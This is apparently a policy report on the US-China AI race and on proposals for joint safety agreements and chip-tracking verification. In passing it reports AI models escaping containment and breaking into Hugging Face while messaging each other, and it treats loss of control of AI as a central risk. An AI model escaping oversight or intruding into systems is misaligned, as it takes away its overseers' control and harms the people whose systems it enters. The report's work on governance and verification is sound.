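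| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | A race between both is stable if C is below | A joint pause is stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 73% | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 88% | 1.4 | 3.6 |

With no gap between the countries, the thresholds are close to those in the worked example. A country that races while its equal pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A leader that already has an 88 percent chance would raise it only to 97 percent, so it would accept the danger for a small gain. A race is therefore hardest to stop when the countries are nearly level. Neither then has reason to slow down alone unless it thinks a catastrophe would be almost nine times as bad as losing the prize.

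The follower has a 12 percent chance of winning, so it has little to lose by breaking a joint pause, and racing alone would raise its chance to 38 percent. It will keep to a pause only if C is above 3.6, whereas an evenly matched side would do so once C reaches 1.6. When the gap is large and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the result is Subversion.

Roussel and colleagues say that Preemption dominates near parity, but their formulas give less reason for pessimism. When neither country leads, a race and a joint pause are each stable over the widest range of costs. Evenly matched countries are therefore the most likely to get stuck in a race, but also the easiest to satisfy with an agreement, because each keeps an even chance. The formulas also support the objection that the longer American lead McGuire wants would make joint restraint less attractive to China. However, the model doesn't include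 chip controls, and McGuire would answer that a China short of chips could not race effectively even if it wanted to.

The thresholds depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. If the loser kept 30 percent of the prize, the thresholds for equal countries would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If the model had twice as much uncertainty, so that the more capable country won less reliably, they would be 0.8 and 2.2.

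In these models, each country chooses once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β.

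The outcome depends on the race's hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster would strike. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slow pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, a slower pace is stable and permanent racing isn't. In between, both are possible. Besides making AI safer, faster safety research (a higher g) makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with it gives up less speed. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

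A deal based on the cooperative outcome would require the United States to let China catch up, which containment is meant to prevent. In that outcome, the follower runs at full speed until it catches up, while the leader waits at the limit of what is safe. Then both slow down together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader doesn't wait at all. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader whose rival will always race loses only about 1.5 percent of its payoff by slowing down for a while, but that is enough to make it race. A deal would also be harder to sustain if either side could hide its progress for long.

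### Companies, officials and armed forces

If the United States and China signed a treaty, many people in each country could break it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and the other among a handful of companies. Most models of the race between countries leave out the companies. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that governments guide what their firms do.

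A company may judge the danger differently from its government. If it cares only about profits, the most it can lose is its future profits, however many people a catastrophe would kill. Its C may then be low enough for a prisoner's dilemma even when its government is in a trust dilemma. Competition at home makes this worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed, and once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. To keep an agreement, a government would have to restrain all of its leading companies at once, since each would suspect the others.

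Faster models also earn money long before anyone builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues add these earnings to a version of their game that repeats until one country builds AGI. Cooperation is easier if steady development earns more in the meantime than racing does, and this matters most while AGI seems far away. When AGI seems close, the final prize and danger count for more. If the prize is larger than the danger, the agreement becomes harder to keep as AGI seems closer.

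Officials have motives of their own. American presidents face an election every four years, and Roussel and colleagues point out that short-term political decisions may conflict with a country's long-term interest. An official can take credit for a technological lead now, while a catastrophe may happen under a successor or not at all. The concentration of power that Katzke and Futerman fear could attract a leader who expected to hold that power. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds another motive, the hope that superintelligence would cure ageing in time for the people who built it. The original poster thinks this may influence the heads of laboratories but probably not most government officials.

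Armed forces have an especially strong reason to want an exemption, because they would have to fight a rival that had secretly kept its best systems. This fear may be reasonable even if the rival is honest. Each military's secret project would then justify the other's. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that adding destabilising new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to a game between the two countries intensifies their competition. In an extended version of the game, the accumulating risk of disaster could make cooperation possible.

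A country can also break an agreement without its leaders deciding to. A company may hide a training run, or a ministry may be slow to investigate one. The Commerce Department was slow to investigate Megaspeed even though the rules were America's own. A rival government that discovered such a breach could not easily tell whether it resulted from negligence or government policy.

Domestic pressure can also favour restraint. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited in the LessWrong post, 63 percent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly. In September, Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Their motives may be mixed. Critics quoted by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government limits could mainly protect the companies already in front, which would give those companies the same incentive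 as a leading country.

### When governments misjudge the game

Game theory can show which beliefs would support an agreement, but not which ones the two governments hold. The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model comes from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely. At that risk, a government in the worked example would prefer racing alone to joint restraint until C reached 2.3. If it put the risk from a lone racer at 5 percent, the threshold would be 9, and at 1 percent it would be 49. Two governments could agree on how terrible a catastrophe would be and still differ on whether racing alone is better than joint restraint, because one of them thought a catastrophe unlikely.

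Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety in October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit the following month. This is good evidence of public concern but weaker evidence of how a government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", a remark quoted by Rendall and colleagues. A president who believed that literally would value winning very highly, but it may be a slogan.

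Public statements are also poor evidence because a government that wants its rival to slow down has an incentive to exaggerate the danger, and one that wants better terms has an incentive to seem willing to race. Each side therefore has reason to discount what the other says about losing control of AI, even when the other side is sincere.

Governments may also misjudge who is ahead. AI is harder to count than missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. The estimates of Kimi K3's lag, for instance, differed widely. Roussel and colleagues suspect that such uncertainty would make a pause easier to sustain, because neither country could be confident of winning, but Rendall and colleagues fear that both countries might enter a confrontation, each expecting to win. Uncertainty could have either effect, depending on whether leaders recognise how little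 they know.

One reckless government is enough to start a race. If American leaders put C at 1 and Chinese leaders put it at 4, the Americans race whatever China does, and the Chinese then do better by racing too. The positions could also be reversed. Two cautious governments can still end up racing if they misjudge each other. Suppose both put C at 4 but each believes the other puts it at 1. Each expects the other to race, so both race, and each gets −0.40 instead of 0.50.

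## What a joint safety agreement could require

The least demanding proposals would have the two governments exchange information to reduce misjudgements, without limiting anyone's AI. The most demanding would ban most frontier training, possibly for decades. Stricter limits require each side to give up more and need more checking.

### Warnings and shared tests

In September 2026 the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The channel would let one government explain, for example, that an attack on the other country's power grid came from a model that had escaped a test and not from its armed forces. Each side would give up only some secrecy about its accidents. The channel would need no inspectors, but a government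 that received no notice could not tell whether there had been no incident or one had gone unreported.

A channel between governments depends on rules that make companies report quickly to their own government, because a government can only pass on what it knows. OpenAI discovered that its models had broken into Hugging Face ten weeks after the first messages among those models. For most of that time, Washington would have had little to report.

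In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, exchange routine information and review incidents. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

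MacCarthy and Schonander recommend an exchange of testing methods that would begin with three risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable output, such as defective code, that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for these risks and how they keep a model inside a safe environment. The two governments might later announce a shared understanding, as Biden and Xi did in 2024 when both said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's, so they only had to negotiate the announcement. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the talks to set red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models, which MacCarthy and Schonander think is too ambitious for now.

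Sheehan sees a second use for these exchanges. American officials can't take Chinese assurances on trust, but in a long technical discussion they can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. This would correct some misjudgements about how well Chinese officials understand the risk, but it wouldn't show how they would weigh it against falling behind.

### Whether sharing safety research helps a rival

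Knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help a developer create it. Sheehan accepts that working out how to test whether a model can discover new pathogens is sometimes close to working out how to build one that can. Automatically graded tests are especially problematic because developers can also train models on them. Sheehan's rule is to share only what adds much more safety than capability, so experts would discuss only their general approach where the details were too risky.

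The Center for American Progress would have both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control, while the United States kept its other AI technology secret. It thinks the United States might benefit even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the American methods into open models used around the world. However, safety research is hard to separate from the technology to be kept secret, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and a better weapon. A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its developer would add much less to the model's power.

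Safer methods could also make racing more tempting. In the earlier worked example, a government that put the loss from a catastrophe at 3 would keep to a joint pause, because breaking it would lower its payoff from 0.50 to 0.40. If shared research cut the risk of racing alone by a quarter, breaking the pause would instead raise its payoff to 0.55. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. The effect on incentives is therefore uncertain, but a rival that races with better safety methods is less likely to cause a disaster.

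Kelly and Beall argue in *Ahead of Beijing* that working with China on risks neither country can manage alone is not a concession. This is convincing for methods that mainly prevent accidents, but less so for research that would also help a Chinese company sell a better model or the Chinese military use one.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals

In May, Bessent proposed keeping AI models away from non-state groups. A shared rule to do this would have to specify which abilities are dangerous, how developers must test for them and what developers must do if a model has them. A list of named models would soon be out of date, because AI's hacking ability doubles every four months, according to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026).

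A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen customers, block dangerous requests and cut off anyone who misuses it. These measures cost it some sales, and an auditor can check them. None of them works for an open-weight model. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a warning from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, that such a model's safeguards are "trivial" to remove. If a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, the developer has to keep the weights private.

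MacCarthy proposes that a neutral body set standards for three dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including open ones, before release. In the United States, cloud companies and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face could host a foreign open model only if it was certified. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. Testing models before release needs much less checking than a limit on training, because auditors examine a finished model and don't have to search for hidden data centres.

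For an open model, the certificate would mean little unless the auditors tested what the model could do with its safeguards removed. Developers could also publish the weights on a site in another country. But Kimi K3 is far too large for an ordinary computer, so a small group would probably have to rent servers to run it, and the cloud company could refuse. That protection will weaken as smaller models become more capable.

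Restrictions on open models would require China to give up more than the United States, because almost all Chinese models are open. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure on these models as an attempt to hold back its companies. Washington is also poorly placed to demand such restrictions, since its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. According to the Center for American Progress, the Trump administration exempted Chinese open models from its licensing system for frontier AI, leaving them with fewer restrictions in the United States than American models. Anthropic warns that criminals could use open models for cyber or biological attacks, but says it has never called for a ban on them, as Willison (2026) notes.

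China's position on open models may still be flexible. In a speech at the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi praised openness but also said that AI must be "secure and controllable". Some experts took this as a hint that China might restrict open models for security reasons. China would probably find a rule about dangerous abilities that applied equally to American models easier to accept than a demand aimed specifically at open models.

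### Agreeing when to slow down

Besides an emergency line and a commitment to publish safety research, the Center for American Progress proposed three results for the September talks. The two governments would define what counts as a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow frontier development. A working group of officials, scientists and companies would meet regularly to discuss how to slow it. The two presidents would issue a joint statement on the risk of losing control of AI. The think tank also suggested that American officials begin by briefing the Chinese on the Hugging Face incident and answering their questions.

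These steps would not limit anyone immediately, but the definition could lead to a limit. It might refer to an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, or to an event, such as a model escaping from its developer. The Center for American Progress recommends starting with a narrow definition but doesn't propose one or specify what slowing down would involve. Agreement could be difficult because Chinese experts and officials use the phrase "loss of control" in many senses.

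China Central Television said that the United States must first prove that any rules bind American companies, and that those companies should submit to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks that Americans have mostly met this condition already. Its best example is an Illinois law that will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But a state law is not a federal promise to China, and a different legislature could repeal it.

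*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. It calls for the option to slow down but does not ask anyone to do so now, as Nolan (2026) also notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees explain that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan.

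OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within about a day of its publication, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic wants its proposed mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible", and Pachocki wrote that developers should coordinate to slow down as needed until they are confident in their safety measures.

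Neither company has committed to a lasting slowdown. This is consistent with their argument that a company that stops alone will fall behind, but it also means their endorsement doesn't require them to do anything until somebody builds the tools. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement and said he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

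Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggested one such tool in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Companies might have to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research and development. That would slow research without limiting the size of any model, but inspectors would need to know how the chips were being used. Kokotajlo would have the United States impose these rules at home first and then invite China to match them. Slowing American research should also slow China, because Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances. But China would probably slow down less, and the American lead would shrink while Washington waited for China to respond.

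### A ban on large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe. They don't expect developers to learn how before building it. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

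| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

The limits are strict. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

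Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a facility declared to the others. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The American rule on rented computing power, by comparison, applies only above the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

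The treaty would also ban some research. Better methods have been cutting the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do what takes about 3,900 today, and inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to keep the limits effective. The ban may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because research is easier to hide than a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

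An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the treaty. It could adopt a policy only if both agreed, and each could veto decisions of the technical body. In an emergency, the technical body's director could lower the training limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. These rules would protect each country from the other, but they would also let either one block a stricter limit after a scientific advance had made the old one unsafe.

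The agreement would require the United States to give up its lead and China to give up the chance to overtake it. Each would admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. In return, China would gain easier access to chips, because the treaty presumes approval for sales between members as long as the technical body can track the chips. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both governments, so the United States could keep part of its containment policy by denying China the best equipment.

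Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI and that governments could abuse their new powers to monitor research. They also say neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept it. Their case for a decades-long halt depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. They think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but they would not count on that being enough.

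### A slowdown with open research

The AI Futures Project chose a different design. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) introduces "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the text, describes the main steps:

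1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that each can audit.
2. They stop all new training while they negotiate the rules.
3. Training resumes under a ceiling on what models can do, and both countries raise it at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use these systems to work on alignment.
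5. They go on to superintelligence only when they are confident that it will be safe, which the scenario puts at around 2040.

During the slowdown, frontier developers would publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques, but keep customers' conversations and the weights of the best models private. The project calls this "total research transparency". Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes AI more capable, whereas Plan A would let much of it continue where everyone could see it and object. This openness fails Sheehan's test for sharing by design, since the plan is meant to let other companies and countries catch up. Chinese companies would gain time, along with methods that American companies now keep as trade secrets.

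The AI Futures Project prefers this to a complete halt because it expects any treaty to break down eventually, and because secret projects become more dangerous the longer a halt lasts. It estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country using the rest in secret would need more than a decade to build superintelligence. The plan is meant to finish before then. But continuing to build data centres is also dangerous, because both countries could race much faster if the deal collapsed. The plan would therefore put new Chinese data centres in Canada and new American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could threaten them without starting a war at home.

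Plan A has no common regulator. Each government would regulate its own companies and could see what the other's companies were doing. The forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. The scenario's wording supports this criticism, since it says that if one side dislikes the other's research, "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". Scher and colleagues provide a procedure, but two governments with vetoes could deadlock under it too.

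Friedman raises a more serious objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. China would like the plan because it offers access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept the American lead as containment. The plan's defenders answer that China is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie, but that explains only why China would sign. An American government would sign only if it feared losing control of AI more than it valued being ahead. The plan's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

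### Two countries or all of them

The United States and China could reach an agreement faster than a hundred governments could. Scher and colleagues keep their proposed council small so that it can change the rules quickly. The two countries could also put strong pressure on others, because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from a few companies that depend on one or both of them. Other countries would join to get chips or, if that incentive was not enough, to avoid sanctions. Taiwan makes most AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. It could declare itself bound by the treaty, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

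How well a two-country agreement would work without other countries depends on what it limits. An incident channel works well between two governments. A rule against publishing dangerous weights could fail if a single developer elsewhere ignored it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused training without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two governments could therefore start alone, but they would have to bring in other countries within that time.

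The Astral Codex Ten post says that bringing in other countries is not strictly necessary, because none of them can do much with AI alone. That seems too confident. Chinese companies have trained models on chips in Southeast Asia, so a data centre can matter even if its host country has no frontier developer. The Netherlands and Japan, whose chipmaking machines the deal would depend on, might also resent permanent limits written by the United States and China. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules.

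For less demanding measures, the choice is mostly about when to involve other countries. The Center for American Progress wants the United States to consult its allies before it seriously considers any joint testing or regulation with China. MacCarthy and Schonander would begin with the two countries and later form a wider network of technical experts with no regulatory powers. A network of government AI safety institutes has existed since November 2024, but China was not among its initial members.

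### Whether a weak agreement is worse than none

Some critics fear that modest talks will lead to serious limits. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports discussing shared concerns and setting up crisis channels, but opposes any enforceable limit because other nations could use it to catch up with or overtake the United States. Others worry that governments will sign a weak agreement and act as if they had dealt with the danger. The Center for American Progress considered an American proposal that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" against cyberattacks, and judged it insufficient after the July incidents.

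An agreement could give officials false comfort, and the risk depends on what it promises. An incident channel provides only warnings, so it gives officials little excuse to neglect anything else. Sheehan acknowledges that parallel safety work may not be enough. A joint statement that humans must keep control of AI is riskier, because a politician could cite it as a reason not to regulate even though it would not have changed how any developer trains a model.

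Modest steps can also prepare for larger ones. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and *Pacing the Frontier* asks for tools that a later agreement would need. Such steps are most useful if they produce something negotiators can reuse, such as a common test or a procedure for reporting accidents. A promise to slow down if there is a "genuine security threat" would do little without an agreed definition, because each government could keep denying that its own models posed one.

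## Finding and counting AI chips

A government that agrees to limit AI training will want to know whether its rival could break the limit in secret. Data and algorithms are hard to track because people can copy them in seconds and keep them anywhere. Chips are easier to track because each one is in a single place and uses a lot of electricity, and few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories worldwide produced chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023. A big training run also needs thousands of chips working together, which makes it what *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls a "reasonably visible industrial event".

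Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a limit into three tasks for inspectors: following new chips from the factory, finding existing chips, and making sure nobody misuses the chips being monitored. They think the search for existing chips will fail first, because a small group of chips is much harder to find than a large one.

### How many chips a forbidden run would need

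In practice, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw nearly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. A run of 10²⁴ operations over the same period would need only about 290 chips and less than half a megawatt.

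A patient cheat could use fewer chips and wait longer:

| Operations in the run | H100s needed for 100 days | Power | H100s needed for two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 MW | 40 | 0.05 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | 400 | 0.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 38 MW | 4,000 | 5 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 380 MW | 40,000 | 50 MW |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. That many chips could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days and 2.5 × 10²⁶ in two years. If inspectors could find every site above this size and none below it, they could enforce a limit of 10²⁷ on any run at a single site, but not one of 10²⁵.

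Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which cap training computation, at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the lowest cap, which leaves the most room for error but is the hardest to check.

Whether a two-year training run is worthwhile depends on how fast AI is improving, since a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates the longest run worth starting as T = 1/(g₁ + g₂ + g₃), where the three rates are the yearly growth in computing per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. T is about four and a half months at today's rates, but it would be about two years under an agreement that restricted chips and research. An agreement that slowed AI would therefore give a cheat more time to finish a secret run.

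### Building a register

An inventory would start with each country's companies and agencies declaring their chips. Inspectors would compare these declarations with the sales records of chip designers and server makers. For new chips, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register in which every advanced chip has a unique identity. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and officials would audit a random selection.

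Scher and colleagues would start with the largest sites, because most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few data centres. Inspectors would be monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the remaining clusters above 16 would take up to two years.

Tracing chips through the market is laborious because some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server makers such as Dell or from small resellers in many countries. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider it impractical to trace every chip and suggest tracing a random sample. They think paper checks would mainly catch unsophisticated cheats, because documents can be forged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres also contain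 many other specialised components, whose suppliers' records might reveal an undeclared site.

### Checking that the chips are still there

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Advanced chips contain secret keys that can be used to prove which chip answered. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer shows much less, because it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a poor connection.

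Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location verification would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips. The method works only on chips that are installed and connected to a network, so it can't find chips in a warehouse. Someone might also evade the check by interfering with the timing or taking control of a server.

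Inspectors could instead choose chips at random by serial number and require the owners to send them in within 24 to 48 hours. If an owner had secretly moved 1 percent of its chips, 300 requests would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the moved chips. Data centres already replace chips that fail, so a few requests would cause little disruption.

Inspectors can also count the chips in person, but they have to make sure the machines are real. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme in which non-working replicas replaced servers already sent to China.

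Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways to check a chip's location and think the United States could introduce all of them within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Visits by inspectors | Established | High | Invasive |
| Inspection through fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
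| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | New | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location check by response time | New | High | Not invasive |

Ansari rates readiness similarly. Governments could already use inspections, rough power monitoring and customs data analysis. A chip register and software location checks need more engineering work but no fundamental research. Location hardware that could withstand serious tampering still needs research.

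Avellar and Grunewald's ratings are for enforcing export controls, where the usual opponent is a smuggler or a dishonest company. A government would be harder to catch, because it controls the networks and the police on its own territory. Their system would also need changes before it could support an agreement with China, because the US Commerce Department would keep the register and American embassies would receive the returned chips. Beijing is unlikely to accept either.

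### Looking for undeclared sites

Either country can search the other by satellite without permission. The best clue to a site with AI chips is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual for such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

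Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software for detecting data centres in satellite images. The software detected every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records can narrow the search. Utilities can easily see a load of 10 megawatts, but metal smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use that much around the clock. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to all such places, including every aluminium smelter, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Electricity records would not reveal a site with its own power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to a few hundred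 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 H100s. A secret cluster could also be inside a declared data centre, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking for hidden rooms.

For clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, Scher and colleagues rely more on sales records, surveillance of the black market and whistleblowers. Even a secret government project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. It is hard to predict how many would report their own government to a foreign one, particularly in China.

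### Splitting a run among many small sites

Developers normally train a model in one building, because the chips have to exchange results after every step. Newer methods let separate sites each train a copy of the model and combine their changes only occasionally. According to Ansari, start-ups have used these methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Those models are far smaller than Kimi K3, and it is unclear whether developers can use the methods to train frontier models.

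Parshall studied whether American electricity records could reveal such sites. Sixteen H100s, with their servers and cooling, use about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 homes. Most businesses use far less at night, so a site with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared the power entering its lines with customers' meter readings to find illegal cannabis growers, and cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent.

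A careful cheat would hide the chips in a business that already used a lot of power. Parshall assumes that the business would have to use at least five times as much power as the chips, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide a group of 16 chips. Inspectors could visit a random sample of these sites. If they visit a fraction f of them and k sites hold hidden chips, their chance of missing all k is (1 − f)ᵏ.

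A run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 131 of these sites. (Parshall assumes a number format in which the chips work twice as fast, so the run takes about half as many chips as in the table above.) Inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site if they visited 2.3 percent of the hosts, or about 2,650 a year. A run of 10²⁵ would need only 13 sites, so for the same chance inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. American workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000. At 10²⁴, the limit in the draft treaty, a cheat would need only two sites, and by the same formula, inspectors would need to make about 91,000 visits a year.

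These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips, and that meter readings have not been falsified. American inspectors could not rely on the readings if the Chinese government was running the secret sites. The draft treaty would also allow a single group of 16 H100s without registration, so inspectors who found one would still have to show that it was working with others.

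### What inspectors could establish today

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has traced just 15 percent of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for even after more work. If these were as fast as H100s, 3 percent of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days.

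Plan A would tolerate losing track of 1.5 percent of chips, because that would be too few to build superintelligence quickly. Today, 1.5 percent of the stock is about 300,000 chips, enough for ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. A count with that margin of error could therefore be good enough to prevent a secret superintelligence project but far too rough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run.

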